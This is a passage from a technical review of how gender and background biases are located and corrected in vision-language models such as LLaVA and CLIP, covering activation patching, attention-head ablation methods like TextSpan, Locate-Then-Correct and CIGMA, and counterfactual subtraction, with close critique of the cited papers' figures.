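Zhao and colleagues kept each photograph the same and changed the gender word in the question. They tested LLaVA-1.5, its successor LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, each with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter models, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3.5. The photographs came from MSCOCO and from FACET, whose annotators recorded each person's occupation and apparent gender. For a photo of a female guard, they would first ask whether there is a female guard in the photo, then whether there is a male guard. The total effect of the swap is the change in the model's tendency to answer "yes".

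On FACET this effect was −0.1155 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper labels this value a difference in logits, but elsewhere it reports a logit change of −0.890 and a change of −0.115 in the probability of "yes", which matches. If the value is a change in probability, naming the wrong gender made "yes" only about 12 percentage points less likely.

The total effect doesn't measure bias by itself, because the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" when the question names the wrong gender. A model that always recognised gender correctly would show a total effect of −1. To isolate a stereotype, one would need to compare the effect for male and female guards, or for guards and nurses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of occupations may affect their results.

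To trace the effect, they used a partial form of activation patching, one layer at a time. If *A₀* stands for the layer's activations on the question with the right gender and *A₁* for those on the question with the wrong gender, they ran the second question with this mixture in place of *A₁*:

$$A_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha A_0 + (1 - \alpha) A_1, \qquad \alpha = 0.4.$$

Setting α to 1 would amount to ordinary patching. Zhao and colleagues averaged the indirect effect over the samples and divided it by the total effect to get the layer's share.

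| Share of the total effect (FACET) | Language layer 0 | Language layer 16 | Language layer 31 | Image encoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33% | 59% | 65% | 34–35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82% | 107% | 111% | 78–79% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 11% | 39% | 50% | about 0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 5% | 25% | 37% | about 0% |

Some shares exceed 100% because Zhao and colleagues calculated the direct effect by subtracting the indirect effect from the total, rather than measuring it separately. At layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the total effect was −0.148 and the indirect effect was −0.165, so the direct effect is +0.017 and the indirect effect's share is 0.165/0.148, or 111%. They stress that this is arithmetic and doesn't mean that one part of the model compensates for another.

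In LLaVA-1.5 the language layers have the largest shares, and the shares grow with depth. Part of this growth may come from the mixing. Each layer's full output is passed to the next, so replacing it completely at every token would recreate the run with the right gender, whichever layer was chosen. With only a 40% mixture, late layers may have an advantage over early ones because fewer layers separate them from the answer, as in Palit and colleagues' noise experiments on BLIP.

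The figures for LLaVA's image encoder are harder to accept, because in the design that *Visual Instruction Tuning* describes, the question's words can't alter the image features. *A₀* and *A₁* should therefore be identical and the indirect effect zero, but the image encoder accounts for about 35% of the effect in LLaVA-1.5 7B and 78% in the larger model, with almost no variation between layers. This looks like a constant measurement error. If the same error affects the 7B model's language layers, removing it reduces layer 31's share from 65% to about 31%.

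InstructBLIP's near-zero values for the image encoder are expected from its design, so the contrast with LLaVA shows little about how the two architectures process gender. The contrast between LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-7B also shows little about this. The paper attributes the shares for LLaVA-NeXT-7B's image layers, 44% on FACET and 48% on MSCOCO, to a different architecture.

The language-layer results also differ between models. In LLaVA-NeXT-13B, the share on FACET peaked at 34% in layer 16 and dropped to 29% in layer 31, while in InternVL3.5 it never rose above 14%. InternVL3.5's total effect, −4.94, must be on a different scale from LLaVA's, because a probability can't change by that much, so its much larger size doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect.

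The wording of the question also changed the map. InstructBLIP's Q-Former, a module between the image encoder and the language model, extracts a small set of vectors from the image features. When the question named a gender and an occupation, layer 31 of InstructBLIP-7B had an indirect effect of −0.274 and the last image layer −0.026. When it mentioned skin, hair colour and hair type but no occupation, the image layers reached −0.268 to −0.274 and the language layers −0.258 to −0.263. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reversal, though the gap is tiny and the total effect was only −0.042, less than a sixth of the indirect effect in either set of layers. They conclude that such a map is specific to a model and a kind of prompt, and that it shows where forced replacement changes the output but not how bias arises.

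### Why the two maps differ

| | GLIP study | LLaVA study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | find listed objects | answer yes or no about gender and occupation |
| Main change | hide the person in the photograph | swap the gender word in the question |
| Output | false detections, men against women | tendency to answer "yes" |
| Parts replaced | attention heads, up to a chosen layer | activations of one layer |
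| Largest effects | image side | deep language layers |

The choice of input largely determines each result. Hiding a person changes only the image, so the effect has to enter through the image encoder. Swapping a word changes only the text, so in LLaVA the effect has to enter through the language model. Image layers can therefore be important in GLIP and language layers in LLaVA without contradiction. A fair comparison would have to change gender both in the photograph and in the question, in the same model, and measure the same output.

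The same procedure can give different results on different models. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained one side of a model at a time on portraits that contradict gender stereotypes, then measured the gap between the model's accuracy on men and on women. On photographs with two people, CLIP's gap was 0.17 after they retrained its text encoder and 0.08 after they retrained its image encoder. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) later traced gender bias in CLIP's image encoder to four heads in the last layer. PaliGemma2, which joins an image encoder to a language model, showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 0.07 after retraining the text side and 0.18 after retraining the image side. Kavuri and colleagues point out that PaliGemma2's text side has about five times as many parameters as its image side, so retraining it can change more of the model.

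A method that reduces bias in one model may fail in another. In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied to LLaVA a method they attribute to Weng and colleagues. A FACET score, where 1 means least biased, fell from 0.927 to 0.737. However, their description of the method only loosely matches the original.

### Does a large effect mark a good target?

If tracing can guide a repair, changing a layer with a large indirect effect should reduce bias more than changing a layer with a small one. Zhao and colleagues tested this on six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In each layer, they multiplied two weight matrices of the feed-forward block by a factor β between 0.5 and 0.9, where smaller values mean a stronger intervention. They measured the change in their bias score, which is the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender. Before the intervention, the score was 0.326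 over 1,000 FACET samples.

| Layer | Average indirect effect | Change at β = 0.5 | Change at β = 0.7 | Change at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | −0.0384 | +0.049 | +0.043 | +0.052 |
| Language 16 | −0.0685 | +0.010 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Language 31 | −0.0755 | +0.153 | +0.182 | +0.189 |
| Image 0 | −0.0390 | +0.176 | +0.183 | +0.194 |
| Image 15 | −0.0404 | +0.158 | +0.160 | +0.161 |
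| Image 23 | −0.0400 | +0.161 | +0.161 | +0.161 |

Language layer 16 had the second-largest indirect effect but hardly changed the score. Image layer 0 had about half the indirect effect of language layer 31 and changed the score just as much. The paper reports a correlation of 0.33 between indirect effect and change in score at β = 0.7. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that a trace doesn't identify good targets without a separate test.

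Six points are too few to show how strong the relationship is. A correlation of 0.33 from six points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.66 to 0.90, which includes both a strong positive relationship and a fairly strong negative one. It would have to exceed 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The six pairs in the table also give a correlation of 0.18, not 0.33. Because all the indirect effects are negative, a positive correlation means that layers with larger effects produced slightly smaller changes. Three of the points are also image layers, whose indirect effects should have been zero.

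Even with only six layers, language layer 16 seems to be a counterexample to the rule that a large effect always marks a good target. But the measured changes may not be reliable. The model is unaltered at β = 1, so the changes should shrink towards zero as β approaches 1, and they do so only at language layer 16. At language layer 31 and image layer 0, the weakest intervention produced the largest change, and at image layer 23 all three values are the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the intervention may not reach image layer 23, but then the change there should be zero, not 0.161. An error in the baseline could explain the pattern, in which case some of the large changes are not effects of the intervention.

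It is also unclear whether a change in this score is an improvement. The paper counts a rise as a reduction in bias, although by its own definition a rise means the model accepts the wrong gender more often. Zhao and colleagues caution that weakening the image encoder may have damaged the model's vision rather than reduced its bias, and they did not check the altered models' performance on other tasks.

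Better evidence for a weak link comes from text-only models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and then edited its weights at various layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the layer's traced effect for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between traced effect and success was −0.13. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for traced effects to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found correlations near zero with other editing methods and other measures of success. They then designed an editing task that closely resembled tracing, in which the model had to give the right answer despite noise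 added to the subject. Traced effects did relate to success in this task, but the choice of layer remained a much better predictor.

In LLaVA, the trace and the intervention also changed different parts of the computation. The trace replaced a layer's activations, which can include information that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream. The intervention scaled the layer's feed-forward weights, which affects only what that block adds. Layer 16 could therefore have a large indirect effect just because gender information passes through it, in which case weakening its feed-forward block would do little to stop that information.

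Even a layer that does write the relevant information may be a poor target for intervention. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in text models' mathematics, gives two reasons. The first is redundancy, which can also hide a head's role in patching. The second is that other layers may counteract the one a researcher has found, so an intervention that leaves them unchanged can have only a partial effect.

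*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compares ways of predicting what happens when a researcher adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. Knowing where the model represents the information did little to improve the predictions. The model's response to a weak intervention was the best predictor of the effect of stronger ones. Using these predictions to choose interventions also gave better results than using one fixed intervention throughout, and did less damage to related knowledge.

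## CLIP: attention heads that read the background

An edit inside LLaVA passes through every later layer before it reaches the answer, so its effect is hard to predict. CLIP's image encoder is easier to analyze because its output is a sum that includes a term from each attention head. A researcher can calculate how much each head's term adds to a photograph's similarity to "waterbird" and then remove that term.

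CLIP is usually tested on Waterbirds without the training that biased Sagawa and colleagues' classifier. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) found that ViT-L, a large CLIP model, recognised 94.8% of landbirds on land but only 47.7% of those on water. It recognised 93.1% of waterbirds on water and 66.2% of those on land. The model had not trained on these composite pictures, so it must have learned to associate birds with backgrounds from the web images and captions in its training data. The association is strong. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that background patches ranked above the bird in similarity to the text in every group of Waterbirds images.

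### Splitting the score into heads

Besides the image patches, CLIP's encoder processes one extra position, the class token, and only the vector at this position becomes the output. Write *c* for the term that head *h* in layer *l* adds there. The image vector is then

$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h} c^{l,h} + r, \qquad c^{l,h} = \sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1},$$

where *z_i* is the vector at position *i*, *α_i* is the attention that the class token pays to it, *W_VO* combines the head's value and output matrices, and *P* maps the result into the space that images share with text. The remainder *r* comes from the feed-forward blocks and the starting value. If *t_w* and *t_l* are the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", the score splits in the same way:

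$$y \propto \sum_{l,h} \langle c^{l,h},\, t_w - t_l \rangle + \langle r,\, t_w - t_l \rangle.$$

The following invented example has three heads and no remainder. The background head contributes −5 on land backgrounds and +3 on water backgrounds, so it averages −1 over equal numbers of each.

| | Mallard in a forest | Grebe on a lake, half hidden by reeds |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, shape of the bird | +3 | −1 |
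| Head B, background | −5 | +3 |
| Head C, colour | +1 | 0 |
| Sum | −1 (landbird) | +2 (waterbird) |
| Sum with head B at its average | +3 (waterbird) | −2 (landbird) |

Replacing head B's output with its average makes CLIP classify the mallard correctly, but CLIP no longer recognises the grebe, which it had identified only because of the lake. Removing a background head should therefore improve accuracy on images where the background is misleading and reduce it somewhat on images where the background is a useful clue.

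### TextSpan: describing a head in words

A head's term can be compared with any sentence, not only with the class names. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to find out what each head responds to. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with a head's outputs on many images and a pool of 3,498 short descriptions that they obtained from ChatGPT. It repeats two steps:

1. Compare every description with every output, and select the description whose similarity varies most from image to image.
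2. Subtract that description's direction from all the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next selection captures something new.

The top descriptions for head 2 in layer 22 of ViT-L included "Urban park greenery" and "Urban subway station". Those for head 11 in layer 21 named places such as the Arizona desert and Alberta. Some other heads responded to colours, letters or the number of objects, but many had no single theme. The group described only the 64 heads in the last four layers, because replacing the terms of all earlier attention layers with their averages hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

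The researchers then read the descriptions, marked the heads related to geography or location, and replaced those heads' terms with their averages. In ViT-L, this raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 73%.

| ViT-L on Waterbirds | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% | +25.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% | +11.6 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% | +0.1 |
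| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% | −1.0 |

Nearly all the gain was in the two groups with a misleading background, as expected if the heads carried background information. But about half of the background's influence remained. The accuracy gap between landbirds on land and landbirds on water shrank from 47.1 to 22.0 points, and the equivalent gap for waterbirds shrank from 26.9 to 14.3. In the largest model, ViT-H, worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

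Some of the remaining influence may travel by indirect routes that this method does not measure. Gandelsman and colleagues count only what a head adds directly to the final sum. (They call this a "direct effect", but it is not the direct effect of the mediation formulas above.) When they replaced a head's term in the sum, later layers still received the head's original output and could pass the background information on. In activation patching, later layers receive the replaced output instead. When a head writes information about the forest into the patch positions, it adds nothing to the sum, but a later head may move that information to the class token.

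### Locate-Then-Correct: comparing errors with successes

TextSpan relies on human judgement to choose the heads. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Locate then Correct*, automates the choice with a method called Locate-Then-Correct (LTC). LTC uses only images with misleading backgrounds and divides them into those CLIP classifies wrongly and those it classifies correctly.

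For each image, the method finds the head that pushes hardest towards the answer CLIP gave. Let *p_wrong(h)* be the share of wrongly classified images in which this is head *h*, and *p_right(h)* the share of correctly classified ones. The head counts as spurious if

$$p_{\text{wrong}}(h) - p_{\text{right}}(h) > \gamma,$$

and as a class head if the difference exceeds γ in the other direction. The threshold γ is one divided by the number of heads that come first at least once. If ten heads do, γ is 0.1, and a head that comes first in 40% of the errors and 10% of the successes counts as spurious. The reasoning is that the background argues for the wrong class in all of these images, so the strongest push in an error probably comes from a head that responds to the background, and in a success from one that responds to the bird.

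When Yeo and colleagues used all images in the comparison instead of only those with misleading backgrounds, the method confused the two kinds of head in the smallest model, ViT-B, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 15%.

LTC replaces the spurious heads' outputs with their averages and strengthens the class heads. For the second step, the researchers asked GPT-4o for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and turned each pair of contrasting features into a direction *u* of length one by subtracting one text vector from the other. They then changed each class head's output to

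$$c \leftarrow c + \langle c, u \rangle\, u,$$

which doubles the part of the output that lies along *u*. This is activation reweighting applied to one direction rather than to a whole head. The paper illustrates such a pair with "water background" and "land background", which is the spurious cue itself, so the benefit depends on applying the step to heads that carry little background information.

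Half of the 5,794 test images have a misleading background. The table compares LTC with TextSpan and with two methods that don't work on individual heads. Roboshot removes or amplifies directions in the whole image vector, and Ortho-Cali adjusts the text vectors.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP unchanged | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
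| Roboshot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| LTC | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| LTC without true group labels | 61.8% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| LTC, only averaging out spurious heads | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| LTC, only strengthening class heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |

LTC normally needs a background label for each image it uses to locate heads. In the version without true group labels, CLIP predicts the background. This version worked slightly better than the one with true labels in the two larger models, but in ViT-B it did worse than both TextSpan and Ortho-Cali.

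The last two rows show that most of the improvement comes from strengthening the class heads. In ViT-L, averaging out the spurious heads added 7.3 points and strengthening the class heads added 28.4, while doing both added 30.1. Averaging out still helped, even though LTC selected only one of the model's 384 heads as spurious. But the 74.6% is mainly evidence that the class heads are useful, rather than that the method blocked a path from the background to the prediction.

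TextSpan's result for ViT-L is also 11 points below the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues obtained. The unchanged models scored differently in the two studies, so the set-ups were not identical. Yeo and colleagues point out that people may disagree about which heads to implicate based on the same descriptions.

LTC can also supplement training. Yeo and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's image vectors with the method from *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to difficult examples. Applying LTC to the heads afterwards raised worst-group accuracy from 72.3% to 86.4% in ViT-B and from 85.7% to 89.1% in ViT-H.

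The gains were much smaller on CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the researchers reused the spurious heads they had located on Waterbirds. Accuracy on the 5,926 photographs with unusual surroundings rose from 54.8% to 55.2% in ViT-B, from 66.1% to 66.3% in ViT-L and from 72.7% to 73.8% in ViT-H. That is roughly 24 more correct photographs for ViT-B and 12 for ViT-L. LTC still did best, because the three other methods all lowered accuracy. However, the heads located on Waterbirds seem to explain few of CLIP's errors on other animals.

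GenderBias-VL contains generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. Yeo and colleagues measured the gap between CLIP's accuracy on men and on women. In the ten occupations where each model was most biased, LTC reduced the average gap from 74.0 to 10.0 points in ViT-B, from 54.7 to 18.0 in ViT-L and from 67.7 to 27.4 in ViT-H. Ortho-Cali, the strongest alternative, left gaps of 29.7 to 36.2 points. Across all test occupations, the two methods performed similarly, with Ortho-Cali slightly better in the larger models. The version of LTC without true labels gave the same results as the full version because CLIP identified gender correctly in 99% of the pictures.

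### Heads that link the bird to the background

A head that encodes water and a head that associates water with waterbirds would both push CLIP towards misclassifying a woodpecker on a lake. To tell the two apart, Yeo and colleagues had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird. The head that contributed most to this task was not the one that LTC had identified as the source of the errors.

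They then removed each set of heads separately. Removing the heads located with the background task made CLIP much worse at naming backgrounds, while removing the heads located through bird errors did far less damage. Removing this second set also lowered accuracy only a little on a harder test, in which CLIP had to identify bird and background together using sentences such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that these heads encode the association between bird and background rather than either one alone. The caption words that best matched these heads included both bird and background words.

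If this is right, one can weaken the link while leaving CLIP able to recognize backgrounds, which would matter to anyone who also uses the model to sort photographs by habitat. However, the loss of accuracy can also be small if other heads encode the background too. The caption test makes the association more plausible, but a head that encoded bird and background separately would also match both kinds of word. The researchers did not find the same division for gender, where the two procedures selected the same heads.

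### CIGMA: removing a head and measuring the background's influence

LTC infers a head's role from how its contribution varies between images. *CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, CVPR 2026) instead removes each head and measures whether the background then matters less. It does this in larger models that can also answer questions about images, including LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL2-26B.

The method begins with images that the model classifies correctly. For each one, it searches for a small, smooth region that is enough to preserve the model's prediction when an average colour covers everything else. This region counts as the foreground. If *q* is the model's set of class probabilities for the original image and *q_−bg* the set after the background has gone, the background's influence is

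$$B = \mathrm{JS}(q,\, q_{-\text{bg}}),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical and at most log 2, about 0.69. Maliha and Hougen then set a head's weights to zero, run both images again and score the head by the average fall in influence:

$$\mathrm{CIGMA}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(B_i - B_i^{(-h)}\right).$$

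Finally, they prune the 16 heads with the highest scores. Other methods leave the heads alone and subtract the prediction that the background produces on its own. Each head is scored by removing it and rerunning the whole network, so the score includes effects through later layers, which TextSpan and LTC leave out. This takes two runs per image for every head, plus about 250 to find the foreground, or about 1,020 runs per image for a model with 384 heads.

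According to the abstract of *CIGMA*, pruning raised accuracy on three sets of small everyday images by 7.6 to 24.8 points and reduced reliance on the background by 79.5% to 88.1%. In InternVL2-26B, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.9% to 86.2%, and average accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%.

A weaker background cue may not explain all of this. The foreground is whatever region the model needs for its prediction, which isn't necessarily the object. If a model recognises a duck by the water, the search may place the water in the foreground, and the heads that carry information about the water will then score low. The image set also excludes images the model got wrong, which are the ones where a misleading background does harm.

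In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender, which is visible in the face. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* found that in CLIP, object patches outranked background patches on this dataset, the reverse of Waterbirds. Yet pruning heads chosen because they carry background information raised worst-group accuracy by 22.3 points on CelebA, compared with 17.3 points on Waterbirds. The pruned heads may also carry other information, or pruning may help for some other reason.

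The breakdown by layer is also hard to reconcile with the main results. Of the 16 pruned heads, four were in early layers, eight in the middle and four in late layers. Removing only one group lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but removing all three reportedly raises it by at least 7.6. Redundancy could make the joint effect larger than the separate ones, but here the effect would also have to change from a loss to a gain.

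### Would removing other heads have helped too?

Weakening attention heads can improve CLIP even when they weren't chosen for carrying a spurious cue. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (July 2025) reports experiments on image retrieval, where a model has to find the picture that matches a caption. Lin, Chen and colleagues weakened one head at a time in a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads, multiplying the head's attention to the image patches by 0.1 and adding the difference to its attention to the class token. Weakening the best single head raised average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%, and weakening all the heads that had helped individually raised it to 82.5%.

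Lin and colleagues then searched for the best combination of heads, using 1,000 pairs of images and captions. The search typically selected 30 to 40% of all heads. Recall rose by up to 11.1 points. When the search included ImageNet examples, classification accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1 to 1.5 points. As the researchers suggest, some of the selected heads may well carry spurious cues. But the same changes made retrieval worse on pictures of computer code, calculations and text, which implies that at least some of the heads were useful for those images.

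A gain after ablation therefore doesn't prove that a spurious path has been cut. As a check, Gandelsman and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen heads, ten at a time, and reported the best of five attempts. In ViT-L, removing the best random set raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 57.7%, while removing the location heads raised it to 72.9%. Random removal thus achieved ten of the 25 points without any knowledge of what the heads do, though taking the best of five attempts favours the random heads, and a lucky draw may have included some location heads. In ViT-B, removing random heads gained 6.7 points, compared with 11.9 for the location heads.

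Yeo and colleagues' control is harder to interpret because they both averaged out and strengthened random heads. This reduced ViT-L's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 15.2%, far below the unchanged model's. Strengthening the wrong heads could have caused the drop, so the result doesn't show what removing random heads alone would do.

On GenderBias-VL, the same random treatment reduced the gap in the ten most biased occupations from 74.0 to 30.5 points in ViT-B, while averaging out the located heads reduced it only to 43.9. This may be partly because these ten occupations had the largest gaps in the unchanged model, so almost any edit that reshuffles its errors will tend to shrink those gaps. Over all occupations, the random treatment lowered the gap only from 16.3 to 12.2 points in ViT-B, and in ViT-L it raised the gap from 12.9 to 14.6.

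In their supplement, Maliha and Hougen vary the number of pruned heads and the images used for scoring. They find that the ranking of heads is stable, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between repeated runs. This shows that the method keeps finding the same heads, but the supplement describes no test with random heads, so other heads might have been equally good choices. This is a serious gap because audits of other models have located heads whose removal brought no benefit.

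Yasser and colleagues used the most careful control, drawing their random heads from the same layers as the suspected ones. Late heads in CLIP contribute far more to the output than early ones, so random heads from the whole network would often have no effect. Their four gender heads were spread over the last three layers of ViT-L. They measured bias with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 when the predicted occupations are unrelated to gender and 1 when the relation is strongest. Averaging out the four heads lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362, while averaging out ten random sets left it at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

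The comparison somewhat favors the selected heads, because Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that lowered *V* most without reducing accuracy, but did no such search for the random heads. If random sets vary as little as those ten did, though, even the best of 2,400 would lower *V* by only about 0.007, so the search can hardly explain a fall of 0.019. For age, however, removing the three selected heads lowered *V* by only 0.002, which a search of that size could easily produce by chance.

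Even when the heads do carry the cue, removing them can fix some errors and cause others. After Yasser and colleagues averaged out the gender heads, CLIP recognised 29.6% of female doctors, up from 13.4%, but its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points. It had previously labelled so many women as nurses that it got the actual nurses right. As with the grebe, the correction applies to every image, including those in which the cue points to the right answer.

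One alternative is to suppress a head only when it is unusually active. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, did this for heads that respond to writing, which can make CLIP classify a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" appears on the picture. They measured the length *φ* of each head's contribution on images without text, and suppressed the head on a new image only if

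$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta,$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation on the text-free images and *θ* is a chosen threshold. This kept the protection against misleading words at almost no cost in accuracy on ordinary images. It is less obvious how to do the same for backgrounds. Many photographs contain no writing, so a head that responds to writing has a natural resting level, but every photograph has a background.

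## Subtracting what a counterfactual input would predict

Subtraction corrects one answer at a time and leaves the model intact, whereas removing a head changes the model for every input. The researcher runs the model, or one branch of it, a second time on an input without the legitimate evidence, such as a question with no image or a background with no bird. This second output estimates what the spurious cue contributes, and the researcher subtracts it from the first. The method doesn't require finding the heads that carry the cue, but the researcher must decide what to remove from the input.

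### From total effect to a corrected answer

The formula comes from mediation analysis. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, applied it to models that answer questions about images. They noted that on VQA v1.0, an early dataset of such questions, answering "tennis" to every question about sport is right about 40% of the time, and answering "yes" to every question that starts "Do you see a" is right about 90% of the time. A model can learn such language priors without using the image.

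In their causal graph, the question *Q* and the image *V* each affect the answer directly, and they also affect it together through *K*, the knowledge that the model gains by combining them. Let *Z(q, v, k)* be the score of one answer, and let a star mean that the model did not receive that input. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Z(q, v, k) - Z(q^*, v^*, k^*)$$

$$\text{natural direct effect of } Q = Z(q, v^*, k^*) - Z(q^*, v^*, k^*)$$

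$$\text{total effect} - \text{direct effect} = Z(q, v, k) - Z(q, v^*, k^*)$$

The direct effect is the question's effect when the image and the combined knowledge are absent. Subtracting it from the total effect cancels the run without any input, so two runs are enough. The remainder, called the total indirect effect, includes any interaction between the paths, so subtraction treats that interaction as legitimate. The total indirect effect can therefore differ from the indirect effect that activation patching measures (1.5 against 1.8 in the mallard example).

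The invented scores below show a correction that works and one that doesn't. The question is "What colour are the bananas?"

| Input | Green | Yellow | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.4 | 1.9 | yellow |
| Question and photo of green bananas | 2.6 | 3.0 | yellow |
| The same after subtraction | 2.2 | 1.1 | green |
| Question and black-and-white photo of ripe bananas | 0.6 | 2.0 | yellow |
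| The same after subtraction | 0.2 | 0.1 | green |

Subtraction corrects the answer for the green bananas. The black-and-white photo shows no colour, so the fact that most bananas are yellow is the best evidence available, and subtraction causes an error by removing it. Subtracting only half of the question's scores gives the right answer in both cases (2.4 against 2.05 for green, and 1.05 against 0.4 for yellow). Many methods therefore include a strength factor that sets how much to subtract. The derivation implies a factor of 1, so any other value must be tuned.

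Niu and colleagues also wanted to keep what they call good language context, such as the words "what colour" ruling out "tennis" as an answer. They trained three branches, one each for the question, the image and the two together. They replaced the score of a missing branch with a learned constant that is the same for every answer, which assumes that a model with no information guesses uniformly. Adding the three scores would have cancelled the question's score in the subtraction, which amounts to discarding that branch. They used non-linear combinations instead, so the question's score still influences the result.

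They tested the method on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. One version raised a base model's accuracy from 39.7% to 49.7% and hardly changed its accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 (63.5% to 63.7%). But the gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 74.8%, and to a lesser extent from questions about numbers. On all other questions, the category that includes colours, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 45.2%.

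Some recent image-text models use a similar subtraction, called visual contrastive decoding, for each word they generate. It compares the scores for the real image *v* with those for a noised copy *v\**. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, showed how it relates to the formula above:

$$(1+\alpha)\,Z(q, v) - \alpha\, Z(q, v^*) = Z(q, v) + \alpha\,[Z(q, v) - Z(q, v^*)].$$

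The term in brackets is the total indirect effect, here without a separate *K*, and the original scores stay in the sum. Dividing the sum by 1 + α shows that it ranks the answers in the same order as the original scores minus α/(1 + α) times the counterfactual scores. This factor is one half when α = 1.

Tang and colleagues also counted errors that a language prior could explain. On 16% of 13,251 test questions, LLaVA-NeXT gave the same wrong answer with the real image and with two images stripped of content. Qwen2-VL did so on 11%. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some of these matches are probably coincidences.

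### CLUE: subtracting the direct effect of words

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to videos of people giving opinions. In MOSEI, a collection of about 23,000 clips, the word "movie" appears more often in negative clips than in positive ones, so a model may learn to treat it as a sign of dislike. Their method, CLUE, assumes a graph with two routes from the text to the predicted sentiment. The direct route carries the spurious correlations. The other route combines text, sound and video, so that a smile and an excited voice can draw the model's attention to "great" instead of "movie".

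CLUE adds a small text model with score *Y_t* to an existing multimodal model with score *Y_m*. For the counterfactual, a learned value *Y_m\**, the same for every clip, takes the place of the multimodal score. The corrected score is

$$\log\sigma(Y_t + Y_m) - \tau \log\sigma(Y_t + Y_{m^*}),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ the strength of the subtraction.

Sun and colleagues built a test in which the old correlations no longer hold, using an algorithm that swapped clips between two sets until the links between words and sentiment differed strongly between them. They then added CLUE to three multimodal models. The table gives each model's accuracy at separating negative clips from all others, with and without CLUE.

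| | MOSEI, shifted test | MOSEI, ordinary test | MOSI (a smaller set), shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAG-BERT | 74.6% → 78.3% | 82.8% → 84.6% | 75.6% → 77.3% |
| MISA | 74.5% → 77.2% | 82.2% → 84.5% | 75.9% → 78.3% |
| Self-MM | 74.7% → 77.8% | 83.7% → 84.5% | 76.7% → 78.8% |

The researchers subtracted the text's effect only for the shifted tests and used the total effect for the ordinary test. This preserves useful word cues, but it requires knowing in advance whether the old correlations still hold, and someone using the model often won't.

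The gains on the ordinary test must have another source, which may also account for part of the gains on the shifted tests. One possible source is that CLUE treats sentiment as a set of classes, while the original models predicted a number. The text model does matter, since the MAG-BERT version scored only 74.4% on the shifted MOSEI test without it. But this comparison doesn't separate the text model's influence during training from the effect of subtracting its prediction.

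The graph is also questionable because it treats the whole direct effect of the text as spurious, although "it was great" is good evidence of a positive opinion even without a smile. The multimodal route also contains spurious correlations, because it learns from the same clips. In one example from the paper, the text model and the multimodal model both favoured "positive", apparently because of words such as "example" and "believe", and the subtraction produced the correct answer, "negative". The same subtraction could overturn a correct answer that both models favour.

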